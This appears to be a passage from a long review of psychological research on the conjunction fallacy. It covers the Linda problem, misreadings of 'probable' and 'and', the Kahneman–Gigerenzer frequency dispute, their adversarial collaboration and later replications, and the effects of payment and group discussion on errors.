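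Adjusting the answers afterwards worked better. The researchers changed each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. The correction used no new information about the prisoner, which shows how much of the original error came from assigning too much probability overall.

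These analysts had worked in intelligence for an average of only 14 months, and knowledge of a real region would be little help in judging an imaginary tribe. The experiment therefore tested people with professional training in analysis more than veteran specialists. A different kind of teaching can also help analysts. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that 43 analysts gave more consistent probabilities after a brief lesson in how to organise the information in a problem.

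### Accurate forecasters and consistent ones

Physicians and analysts may be experts in their subject without being experts in prediction. Superforecasters come closer to being experts in prediction. The research arm of the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people estimated the chances of political and economic events, and each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters.

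Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether superforecasters were also better at reasoning consistently about probability. They ran two surveys, with 173 superforecasters in the first and 67 in the second, and compared the superforecasters with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates. Some problems asked participants to revise a probability after a medical test result, and others asked them to choose the most informative evidence. The superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every kind of task.

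None of the tasks tested the conjunction rule, so it is unknown whether superforecasters would have avoided the error made in Istanbul. The comparison also does not show that forecasting practice improved their reasoning. They were unusually well educated, scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster, and in some cases had studied probability. Any of these could have helped with both the forecasts and the problems.

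Mellers and colleagues also note that most earlier research found only a weak connection between consistency and accuracy, citing as one example a 2005 study by Adam and Reyna of health professionals' estimates of infection risk. The football bettors fit this pattern, since those who predicted better were less consistent. A person can know a lot about which teams are strong and still combine two probabilities badly. Someone can also obey every rule of probability and be badly wrong, for instance by giving the same 90% chance to an invasion and to a suspension that follows it.

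Some evidence suggests that consistency helps identify good forecasters within a group. Mellers and colleagues describe studies in which giving more weight to consistent people improved the accuracy of a group's combined forecast by more than 30%. But when Mandel and colleagues tried this weighting on their intelligence analysts, it did slightly worse than a plain average of the corrected answers.

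Experience improves accuracy most where people soon learn whether they were right. Mellers and colleagues name weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as experts whose stated probabilities match how often things happen in their own fields. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe review the research and conclude that experts often judge probabilities poorly when they lack background data or feedback on outcomes. The forecasters at the Istanbul congress faced this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union had maintained diplomatic relations since 1933, so the forecasters had no series of past suspensions from which to learn how often one happens or what usually causes it.

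## Whether people misread "probable" and "and"

Choosing "feminist bank teller" is a mistake only if participants understood the statements, and the word "probable", as the experimenters did. Some psychologists and philosophers think that many participants did not, and that their answer is a reasonable reply to a different question. Any of four readings could make it defensible:

- "Linda is a bank teller" means that she is a bank teller and not a feminist.
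- "And" means "or", or adds two groups together, as it does in "cats and dogs are welcome".
- "Probable" means "plausible" or "typical".
- The task is to judge how probable Linda's description would be if she had the job, instead of how probable the job is given the description.

If people commit the conjunction fallacy because they misread "probable" or "and", they should stop committing it when a problem rules out the misreading. Experimenters have tested such problems and have also asked participants what they took the words to mean.

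### Grice's maxims of conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to cooperate. In his account, cooperative speakers follow maxims, which include giving as much information as the listener needs (the maxim of quantity) and mentioning only what bears on the topic (the maxim of relevance).

The maxim of quantity explains how participants could read "bank teller" as excluding feminists. When a waiter offers "coffee or coffee with milk", customers take "coffee" to mean black coffee, although coffee with milk is also coffee. Participants who see "bank teller" beside "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may likewise take the shorter statement to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. The economist Colin Camerer suggested in 1995 that participants may make this inference, as Charness,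 Karni and Levin note.

The maxim of relevance could lead participants to the same reading, or to a loose reading of "probable". Someone who applies the conjunction rule can ignore everything about Linda's studies and politics, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that participants expect the description to be relevant. It becomes relevant if they compare feminist bank tellers with non-feminist ones, or if they take "probable" to mean something like "plausible, given what we know about her".

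Tversky and Kahneman also considered Grice's theory and accepted that "feminist bank teller" could be the better answer to a question such as "What do you think Linda is up to these days?", because it tells the listener much more and is only a little less likely to be true. But they doubted that participants told to rank statements by probability would think they were being asked for the most informative one. People also make the error when they estimate numbers or choose bets, where the aim is not to be informative.

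### "Bank teller" as "not a feminist"

Tversky and Kahneman designed the rating-scale version of the Linda problem to discourage this reading. People who must choose between two statements may assume that each excludes the other, because the choice would otherwise be trivial. Rating each statement from 1 to 9 makes sense even when one includes the other. Yet 82% of students broke the rule on the rating scale, almost as many as in the forced choice. The average ratings were 5.6 for the feminist bank teller and 3.5 for the bank teller. The test is not decisive, because these students still saw both statements and could have read them as a contrast.

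With the more explicit wording, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 students still rated the conjunction higher, 16% rated it lower, and the rest rated the two equally. The clearer wording lowered the violation rate by about 25 percentage points.

That drop may not measure misreading alone, since the new phrase also makes the overlap easier to notice. The phrase also raised the statement's rating. When separate groups rated one version each, the averages were 3.3 for "bank teller", 3.9 for "bank teller whether or not" and 4.5 for the conjunction. The first two statements are equivalent, but Tversky and Kahneman suspect that some people took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned towards feminism. In that case, some of the 57% were still misreading the statement.

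Hertwig and Gigerenzer review other attempts to block this reading, including experiments by Messer and Griggs, Morier and Borgida, and Macdonald and Gilhooly. The table shows the violation rates.

| Experimenters | Change to the problem | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | "Whether or not she is active" | 82% | 57% |
| Messer and Griggs | "Regardless of whether or not she is also active" | 77% | 56% |
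| Morier and Borgida | Added "bank teller who is not a feminist" to the list | 80% | 77% |
| Morier and Borgida | Made the equivalent addition to the Bill problem | 77% | 49% |
| Macdonald and Gilhooly | "May or may not be active", about Linda in ten years | 75% | 21% |

The largest drop is the hardest to interpret, because Macdonald and Gilhooly changed both the wording and the date. In most of the other tests, about a quarter to a third of the violations disappeared. In Morier and Borgida's Linda problem, however, the extra statement had almost no effect, even though it should have made clear that "bank teller" did not mean "bank teller who is not a feminist".

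Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people who had completed the Linda problem how they had understood "bank teller". Of the 32 who broke the conjunction rule, 16 said they had taken the phrase to leave open whether Linda was a feminist, the standard reading. The other 16 had assumed something about whether she was one. People asked after answering may describe a reading that justifies their answer, so this method could overstate how many misread the statement.

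The narrow reading of "bank teller" therefore explains some of the violations in direct tests but cannot explain those in indirect tests. Participants who saw only "bank teller" had no contrasting statement to suggest that Linda was not a feminist, yet they ranked it about as low as those who saw both statements. The physicians' own accounts of how they had read a single symptom suggest that the narrow reading did not play much part in the medical problems either.

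### What people take "probable" to mean

In everyday language, "probable" can mean "credible". To find out whether people understood the Linda problem this way, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then imagined explaining the task to a non-native German speaker who did not know the word for "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer classed only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases as mathematical, a category that included "frequency" and "certainty". The most common paraphrase, "possibility", came up nine times.

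The students also chose the terms that best matched their understanding from a list of 13. Of their 64 choices, 56 were non-mathematical. "Possibility" was again the most common, followed by "conceivability", "plausibility" and "reasonableness". Of the 15 students who broke the rule, 12 had given no mathematical paraphrase.

Not all of these meanings would excuse the answer. If "probable" means "possible", the answer is still wrong, because if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller. "Plausible" is a better defence, because adding a fitting detail can make an account of someone more plausible. The students also explained the word only after ranking the statements, so some may have described how they reached their answer instead of what they thought the question meant.

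Hertwig and Gigerenzer's second experiment kept the word "probable" but added a task for some of the students, who were in Salzburg. Before judging probability, these students rated how typical Linda was of each category. This gave her description a purpose. It also gave students reason to look for another meaning in "probable", because they had already judged typicality. Of the students who rated typicality first, 59% violated the conjunction rule, compared with 88% of those who did not. When students thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the difference so much larger, and each group had only 22 to 24 students.

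In the group that rated typicality first and thought aloud, 16 students ranked the feminist bank teller last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers. Seven instead thought that nobody would be both, because the two did not go together. These seven obeyed the conjunction rule because of that belief, not because they saw that one group contained the other.

Replacing the word "probable" also leaves it unclear whether people misread it. Macdonald and Gilhooly asked some participants to rank the statements by how believable they were, and the average ranks hardly changed. Hertwig and Gigerenzer see this as evidence that people take "probable" to mean "believable". But people who understood "probable" in its mathematical sense and judged by resemblance, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed, could have produced the same ranks.

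A better test is to tell participants which meaning to use. Donovan and Epstein instructed people to treat the Linda problem as a statistical one and to ignore distracting information. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, the violation rates in that study were about 30 percentage points below the usual median of 87%, so more than half of the answers still broke the conjunction rule. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002) avoided the word "probable" by asking for bets, and found the fallacy just as often.

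People also have less reason to read "probable" loosely when a problem has no personality sketch. Hertwig and Gigerenzer therefore predicted fewer violations in the heart-attack problem and in a question about the tennis player Boris Becker. The rates were 63% and 58%, compared with 88% for the Linda problem. A different sense of "probable" may explain that gap, but it poorly explains why most people still broke the rule when they had almost no description to make relevant.

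### The reverse probability and the tennis problem

Linda's description can be more probable given that she is a feminist bank teller than given that she is a bank teller. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bank tellers are feminists, and that the description fits 10 of the feminists and 9 of the others. It fits 10% of feminist bank tellers but 1.9% of all bank tellers, so a participant who compared these percentages would be right to rank the conjunction higher. That ranking would still be wrong for someone judging how probable each job is given the description, because the 10 feminists who fit it are among the 19 bank tellers who do.

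Tversky and Kahneman allow that this reverse reading may be somewhat plausible for Linda, but they rule it out for the problem about Björn Borg, which assumed that he had reached the Wimbledon final. A participant who reversed that question would be asking how likely Borg was to reach the final given what happened in it, which makes no sense. The reverse reading is equally unhelpful for the heart-attack problem, which barely describes Mr. F.

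Tversky and Kahneman also used the tennis problem to check how people understood the statements. They gave 56 Stanford students possible match results, written as sequences of won and lost sets, and asked them to mark which of the four original statements each sequence fitted. In one sequence, for example, Borg lost the first and third sets but won the other three, and so won the match.

Almost all the people who classified the results used the standard meanings. They accepted "lose the first set but win the match" only when both parts were true, so they had not read the conjunction as "or" or "if". They also accepted "lose the first set" whether Borg went on to win or lose the match, so they had not taken it to mean that he also lost the match. A different group had made the predictions, and classifying results one by one may encourage a more literal reading than forecasting does. Still,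 the wording was clear enough that misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the 72% error rate on this problem.

### "And" as "or"

Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, found that some people answering a version of the Linda problem took "and" to mean the two groups added together. They asked 59 people how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists", then had them shade the group they had counted on a diagram of two overlapping circles. Fourteen (24%) shaded both circles, and their average estimate was 59 women. The 45 who shaded only the overlap estimated 10 on average, which was not significantly higher than the average of 7 that another group gave for "bank tellers". The apparent error in this experiment therefore came largely from the people who had added the groups.

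This ambiguity arises because "and" joins two plural nouns. Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that it does not arise in the original statement that Linda "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", so it cannot explain the 1983 results for Linda. Its role in the newer version is also disputed. Tentori and Crupi's *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (2011) reports two further experiments that used the same kind of check and contradicted Hertwig and colleagues' results.

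Two earlier experiments had tried to block several misreadings at once. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, asked which group would be the most numerous among 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians:

- people with blond hair
- people with blond hair and blue eyes
- people with blond hair who do not have blue eyes

The question doesn't use the word "probable", and "blond hair and blue eyes" clearly describes people who have both. The third option should also keep people from reading "blond hair" as excluding blue eyes. Even so, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes, and 61% chose one of the two conjunctions.

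Hertwig and colleagues suspected that asking for the most numerous group led people to assume that the groups did not overlap. That assumption would be odd here, because every blond person either has blue eyes or does not, so nobody would be left in the first group. But the form of the answer clearly mattered. When they asked 76 people to estimate the size of each group instead, only 17% broke the rule. Most of these people evidently understood "blond hair and blue eyes".

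In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson had people divide money among bets on an event, on that event together with a second one, and on the event without the second. The instructions for the conjunctions stated that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. Violations were still frequent, but the rate depends on what counts as a violation. It was 76% when putting any money on a conjunction counted. Hertwig and colleagues report that participants put significantly more money on a conjunction than on the single event in only a minority of the comparisons. Betting on a conjunction is always a poor choice, because a bet on the single event pays whenever the conjunction does. But someone who spreads money across all three bets has not necessarily judged the conjunction more probable than the single event.

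### "And" as "therefore"

When the added detail is a cause, people can read "and" as meaning more than that both things happen. Hertwig and colleagues asked 80 students whether it was more likely that smoking among German teenagers would fall by at least 15%, or that it would fall by that much and the tobacco tax would rise. The conjunction was chosen by 80% of them. Of those students, 55% said that "and then", "and therefore" or an explicit statement of cause best captured how they had understood "and". Among the 16 students who chose the fall in smoking alone, 14 preferred the plain "and".

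Reading "and" as "and therefore" does not justify the answer. That reading requires the tax to rise, smoking to fall, and the rise to cause the fall, which makes the statement even less probable. The answer is defensible only if students assumed the tax had already risen and then judged how likely smoking was to fall. To test this, Hertwig and colleagues asked one group for the probability of both events and another for the probability that smoking would fall given that the tax had risen. The averages were 26% and 27%, and they were also close for a question about dental insurance.

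The match shows that people gave nearly the same answer to two different questions. They may have misread the conjunction, or they may have understood it and failed to allow for the chance that the tax would not rise. Tentori, Bonini and Osherson argue that using the conditional probability in this way is one way of committing the fallacy.

An earlier result suggests that people do not always substitute one probability for the other. In a version of the heart-attack problem, students who broke the rule estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman asked other students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%.

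Hertwig and colleagues raise the same possibility about the forecasters in Istanbul, who may have estimated the chance that diplomatic relations would be suspended if the Soviet Union invaded Poland. But the forecasters' average answer of 0.47% would be a remarkably low estimate of that chance.

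## Frequency questions and the Kahneman–Gigerenzer dispute

People usually break the conjunction rule less often when they count cases than when they judge probabilities or percentages. Psychologists call the "how many out of 100" wording a frequency format. Tversky and Kahneman showed its effect in 1983 with another version of the heart-attack problem.

They told students about a health survey of men of all ages and occupations. The students estimated what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. Some groups also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the conjunction. Others read that the survey covered 100 men and estimated numbers instead of percentages. The table shows the violation rates, with the number of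 students in brackets.

| | Without the extra estimate | With the extra estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% (147) | 31% (159) |
| Number of men out of 100 | 25% (117) | 11% (360) |

Each change cut the violations by more than half, whether or not the other was also made. Yet switching from percentages to counts makes no mathematical difference, since 25% of 100 men is 25 men. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that counting leads people to picture individual men, which makes it easy to see that the older heart-attack patients are included among all the heart-attack patients.

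In 1983 they contrasted this success with the Linda problem, where arguments, bets and the phrase "whether or not" had helped much less. Fiedler (1988) then found, in *The Dependence of the Conjunction Fallacy on Subtle Linguistic Factors*, that counting also reduces errors on the Linda problem. His participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers and, immediately afterwards, how many were feminist bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) report in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that the participants made few errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1996) says in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that frequency questions reduce violations on the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less.

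These two articles appeared together in *Psychological Review*. Kahneman and Tversky were answering several years of criticism from Gigerenzer, who thought the frequency effect exposed a basic flaw in their research.

### Whether the conjunction rule applies to Linda

Gigerenzer set out his philosophical objection in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991). Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases. The mathematician Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". Linda is one woman, so on this view a student who calls her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller has not broken any law of probability. The same defence would cover the forecasters in Istanbul, because they were also judging single events, in 1983.

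Gigerenzer also argues, without relying on frequentism, that a good statistician studies what a problem is about before choosing a rule, whereas Kahneman and Tversky choose the rule first and ignore the content. Asked whether a patient close to death is more likely to die within a week or within a year, a sensible person might answer "within a week", taking the question to contrast the coming week with the rest of the year. Gigerenzer (2001) adds that a question about a single event does not specify a reference class, the group of cases to which the event belongs, so people supply their own. Linda could be counted among all American women, or only among those who studied philosophy.

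*Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* interprets Gigerenzer's position as fairly moderate. On this reading, he accepts that some standards apply to judgments about single events but objects to researchers taking particular standards for granted.

Kahneman and Tversky reply that the conjunction rule rests on logic. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, then she is a bank teller, and people can see this without a numerical probability or a long series of similar cases. They also argue that Gigerenzer's view is too permissive, because if no standard applied to single events, nobody could object to a speaker who gave a 99% probability both to an event and to its not happening.

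Their reply is convincing for the conjunction rule. The choice of reference class can change both estimates, but no group of women contains more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. The dying-patient example works only because "within a year" comes to mean "after the first week", so it is an objection to wording. The health survey is also a problem for the frequentist defence. It asked for percentages of the men surveyed, which are frequencies that even von Mises would accept as a subject for probability theory, and 65% of the students still answered incorrectly.

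### Whether people reason better with counts

Gigerenzer's psychological claim is that people handle frequencies better than the probabilities of single events. In his 1991 article, he supports it with research on overconfidence. In one experiment, 80 people answered general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were in each answer. Their average confidence was 67%, but only 52% of their answers were right. When they estimated how many answers in each set of 50 they had got right, the average estimate was 52% and the true figure was 53%. He and Ulrich Hoffrage also found that giving people counts instead of percentages roughly tripled the share of correct answers on problems about revising a probability after new evidence. They attributed this to counts requiring fewer steps of calculation.

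Kahneman and Tversky answered that frequency estimates can be badly wrong too. In a study by May, students got 72% of their answers right. Their average confidence was 81%, but they estimated that only 63% of their answers were right, so both figures were off by nine points. Participants also had to estimate a count for the question about seven-letter words ending in "ing", which produced one of the largest errors in the 1983 paper.

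Kahneman and Tversky also thought that counting would help only people who could compare the two categories. To test this, they asked Stanford students about 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group of 36 students estimated how many of the women were bank tellers and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists", and 64% of them obeyed the conjunction rule. Two other groups each saw only one of these categories, along with high school teachers. Their median answers were "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for bank tellers and active feminists.

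Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that all frequency judgments are accurate, and that he and his colleagues had developed models to predict when such judgments would fail. He also denied that separate groups can show a fallacy, because nobody in them gives inconsistent answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared this argument to rejecting a drug trial because no patient took both drugs. The comparison is fair if the aim is to show that the added detail raised the estimates, which is all an indirect test can show.

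The two sides disagreed less about the frequency effect than their tone suggests. Kahneman and Tversky complained that Gigerenzer had ignored their discovery of the effect. He replied that he had cited it in every article they mentioned, and that they had left it out of the long discussion at the end of their 1983 paper. Both sides accepted that asking for frequencies reduces errors in direct tests but doesn't eliminate them.

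### Whether "representativeness" explains anything

Gigerenzer also complained that terms like "representativeness" are too vague to count as explanations. When people give too little weight to how common something is, researchers attribute the error to representativeness. When people give it too much weight, researchers can say that people started from that figure and adjusted too little. The theory can therefore explain either result after the fact, but it doesn't predict which will occur. He made the same objection to the claim that frequencies help because they make the answer "transparent", and compared it to Molière's joke that opium causes sleep because of its "dormative" properties.

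Kahneman and Tversky reply that they do not need a precise definition of representativeness because they can measure it. Rankings by resemblance could have differed from rankings by probability, but the two were nearly identical. Kahneman and Tversky also point out that psychologists learned a great deal from rules about how people group shapes by similarity, even though those rules don't predict the grouping in every picture.

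Measuring resemblance makes the theory testable on a given list of statements. But Gigerenzer is right that the theory does not predict when people will set resemblance aside and apply the conjunction rule. That gap became important when the two sides tried to design an experiment together.

### Two explanations of the frequency effect

Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting helps because it makes the overlap between the categories visible. Hertwig and Gigerenzer proposed that it helps by making the question clearer, since "how many" has only one meaning while "probable" has several in everyday use. They predicted that once a question asked for frequencies, stating the size of the group or giving other hints about the overlap would make little difference, and concluded from their experiments that they were right.

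The health survey results support visible overlap as the explanation. Hertwig and Gigerenzer class "percentage" as a mathematical term, so by their account the original version should have produced few errors. Asking for the percentage of men over 55 also cut the violation rate from 65% to 31%, even though it did not clarify the other two questions. Their explanation is more plausible for Linda, because the usual question contains the word "probable".

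The test with 1,000 women also seems to be evidence against them, because the students who saw only one category had an equally clear question. Ralph Hertwig blamed the ambiguous "and" in "bank tellers and active feminists", since anyone who read it as adding the two groups together should give a higher number.

He tested this in Munich in 1997, with three groups of 30 students. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, the average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". The third group read the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", and the error disappeared, with an average of 125. About 30% of the students who saw "and" asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

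### The experiments that both sides designed

Tversky died in June 1996. Kahneman and Hertwig later agreed to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. The three called this an adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001).

Kahneman agreed that "who are" would remove the error, but he thought it would do so because the phrase strongly suggests a subset. He and Hertwig disagreed about "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward English but hard to read as two groups added together. Hertwig predicted that people would not give it a higher number than "bank tellers". Kahneman predicted that they would, because feminist bank tellers would still resemble Linda more.

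The participants also read about James, a rebellious college dropout who came from a Bohemian family and had travelled to Asia to learn crafts. He seemed likely to be an artist but not a Republican. Each group estimated how many of 100 people like Linda or James belonged to only one critical category, so nobody could compare the conjunction with its constituent. In two of the experiments, participants also judged filler categories such as high school teachers. The groups averaged 108 students in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 40 in the third.

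The table gives the average estimates. Bold figures are significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers or Republicans alone.

| Story | Experiment | Fillers | Bank tellers or Republicans | Conjunction with "and" | Conjunction with "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | 1 | 1 | 24.6 | **39.9** | **40.2** |
| Linda | 2 | 0 | 21.4 | **30.4** | 21.8 |
| Linda | 3 | 5 | 14.3 | **26.4** | **22.8** |
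| James | 1 | 1 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
| James | 2 | 0 | 19.8 | **42.7** | 20.0 |
| James | 3 | 5 | 12.7 | **22.9** | **21.4** |

The first experiment supported Kahneman on the Linda problem, and even "who are" raised the estimates, which neither side had expected. But the James problem showed no effect. Hertwig then proposed removing the fillers, and the second experiment came out as he had predicted, which surprised Kahneman. For the third, Kahneman chose to add more fillers and have people rank the categories before estimating, and the effect of "and are" returned.

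Both men concluded that fillers encourage people to compare categories. In the first experiment, about two thirds of participants gave numbers for the critical category and the filler that added up to 100, although the instructions did not ask for this and people like Linda could have many other jobs. These participants seem to have divided the 100 women between the two options. Someone who does that is likely to give feminist bank tellers a bigger share than bank tellers, because feminist bank tellers sound more like Linda.

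Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about the cause of the errors. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, but thought it explained the second experiment well. The results for the James story support him. Without fillers, people estimated 42.7 "Republicans and artists", close to the 45.1 that other participants gave for artists alone. This was more than twice the figure for "Republicans and are artists". One would expect this if many of them had added the Republicans and the artists together.

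He also argued that the choice of fillers can create the effect. The estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 without fillers to 14.3 with five, while the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly changed. The second experiment used students in Ohio and the third used students in California, which weakens this comparison.

Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation refuted, since the two wordings gave nearly the same results in the first and third experiments. He suggested that people who see only one category read it more carefully and notice that "and are" narrows it. He admitted that he thought of this explanation only after seeing the results, and proposed testing it by distracting people while they answered. He also suggested having participants mark their reading of "and" on a diagram, which Hertwig and two colleagues did in the 2008 experiments described above.

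### A larger replication

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 American adults recruited online, registering their predictions and methods in advance. They left out the fillers so that people would have nothing to compare with the critical category. They again gave each group only one category, so participants could not notice the overlap and no second option could make "bank tellers" seem to exclude feminists.

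On average, participants estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 were "bank tellers and are feminists". Both conjunction estimates were significantly higher than the estimate for bank tellers alone. The estimates for the two conjunction wordings differed by less than one person in 100, and the sample was large enough that a true difference of more than about five is unlikely.

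This result contradicts the second experiment of 2001, in which the wording "and are" removed the error. It is evidence against Hertwig's explanation, because the clearer wording made no difference. It also undermines Kahneman's idea that people analyse a category carefully when they see it alone, since these participants saw no fillers either.

The James problem again produced no conjunction error. The averages were 18.4 for Republicans, 15.2 for "Republicans and artists" and 15.6 for "Republicans and are artists". Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the description of James did not fit an artist well enough. Participants estimated that 36 of 100 people like James were artists, and that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists.

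The gap between the likely and unlikely categories predicts the results for "and are" better than the presence of fillers does. Across both stories in all four experiments, "and are" raised the estimates significantly in all four cases where the gap was at least 33 points and in none of the four where it was under 27. There are only eight cases, and part of the pattern is automatic, because a low estimate for bank tellers both widens the gap and is easier for the conjunction to exceed. Averaging the two constituents would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern does not establish representativeness as the cause.

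*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists only this replication of the 2001 experiments and classifies its outcome as mixed.

The Istanbul study left open whether the bare outcome seems too unlikely or the detailed one too likely, and the estimates for Linda help answer this. Participants who saw only "bank tellers" put the figure at ten in every 100 women, which is already far too high. At that rate, more than 12 million American women would work as tellers. These participants had therefore not underestimated the category by overlooking feminists, and those who read the more detailed description were even further off.

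## Money, group discussion and statistical training

Researchers have also tried to improve people's answers without rewording the statements about Linda, by paying participants for correct answers, letting them discuss the problem, and teaching them the conjunction rule. Each method has reduced errors in some experiments, but those participants could see both the conjunction and its constituent.

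### Bets on Linda and on a die

Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on if they could win $10. Of these students, 56% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", compared with 85% of other students who were asked which statement was more probable. The bet was hypothetical, so money can't explain the drop. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that thinking about a bet draws attention to the conditions under which it pays, which helps some people see that "bank teller" is the safer choice.

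They used real money in a game with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students chose one of three sequences of green (G) and red (R), and would win $25 if it came up on successive rolls at any point in 20 rolls:

- RGRRR
- GRGRRR
- GRRRRR

GRGRRR is RGRRR with an extra G in front, so whenever GRGRRR comes up, a bet on RGRRR wins too. RGRRR can also win without completing GRGRRR, if it follows a red roll or comes up on the first five rolls. Over 20 rolls, RGRRR has about a 12.5% chance of appearing and GRGRRR about an 8% chance.

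The longer sequence nevertheless looks more like the product of a mostly green die, because a third of its rolls are green instead of a fifth. When 50 other people ranked the sequences by how representative they were of the die, 88% put GRGRRR first. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on it, compared with 62% of the 135 who only imagined playing.

Choosing GRGRRR over RGRRR reduced a student's chance of winning the $25 prize by between four and five percentage points, which lowered their expected winnings by only about $1.10. A larger prize might have made students think harder, but interviews suggested that few had noticed that GRGRRR contained RGRRR. The error persisted when the extra roll came at the end. Of 59 new participants choosing for a hypothetical prize, 63% preferred RGRRRG to RGRRR, although the first five rolls were identical.

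Research on other tasks also suggests that extra effort is not always enough. *Reducing cheap talk?*, a paper on payment and people's judgments of their own memory, describes Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 studies. They concluded that pay helps only if it makes people try harder and trying harder improves performance. In a few studies, pay made performance worse, presumably because people switched to a more laborious but less accurate method.

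### Paying for the correct answer

In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, the two-statement version of the Linda problem. Some students received $2 whatever they answered. The others were told that there was a correct answer and that they would receive $4 for choosing it. Among students who answered alone, 58% of those paid a flat $2 and 33% of those offered $4 committed the fallacy.

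The payment may not explain all of the difference between the groups, because only the paid group learned that there was a correct answer. That information alone could have corrected anyone who thought, as one of Tversky and Kahneman's participants did, that they were being asked only for an opinion. Separating the two effects would have required another group that knew there was a correct answer but was offered no bonus for it.

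The benefit of payment also depended on a small detail of the problem. When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single" from Linda's description in other sessions, the error rate among students who answered alone was 36% without the bonus and 28% with it. If the students in these sessions were otherwise similar, removing one word reduced unpaid errors almost as much as offering $4 did.

The 2023 meta-analysis drew on more evidence, covering 3,276 participants, and found a smaller effect. The average error rate was 55% without payment and 45% with it. Most of the individual studies had found no statistically significant benefit, but the combined effect was significant, at 0.19 standard deviations. Payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the number of correct answers for each wrong one) by 1.4. The result was unusually favourable in the main experiment by Charness and colleagues,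 where payment multiplied the odds by 2.8 for students who answered alone.

The meta-analysis found no sign that larger payments worked better. The benefit of payment also looked relatively smaller when the researchers compared percentages of correct answers instead of odds, which suggests that it came partly from studies where few people answered correctly. If payment raises the share of correct answers from 5% to 7%, for example, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 1.4, but 93% of people still answer incorrectly.

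Payment has a similar effect on other reasoning problems. A companion meta-analysis by Yechiam and Zeif, *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, found that payment improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested 1,706 people on problems representing six biases, including the conjunction fallacy. Paying for accuracy helped a little overall. Encouraging people to think slowly helped slightly at most, while making them answer quickly clearly worsened their performance.

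### Answering in pairs and threes

Charness and colleagues also had some students discuss the Linda problem in pairs or groups of three, whose members could then give different answers. The table shows the share of students who committed the fallacy. The two columns headed "if one convinces all" show what that share would have been if each member were as likely to find the correct answer as a student working alone, and anyone who found it always convinced the rest of the group.

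| | No bonus | If one convinces all | $4 bonus | If one convinces all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | – | 33% | – |
| Pairs | 48% | 34% | 13% | 11% |
| Threes | 26% | 20% | 10% | 4% |

A group should do better than a person alone even if discussion teaches nobody how to reason, because it is more likely to include someone who sees the answer. In every case, the groups did worse than this advantage alone would predict, so discussion did not produce extra insight on average. Some students who chose correctly failed to persuade their partners. Only one member was right in 6 of the 47 pairs and in 3 of the 29 groups of three.

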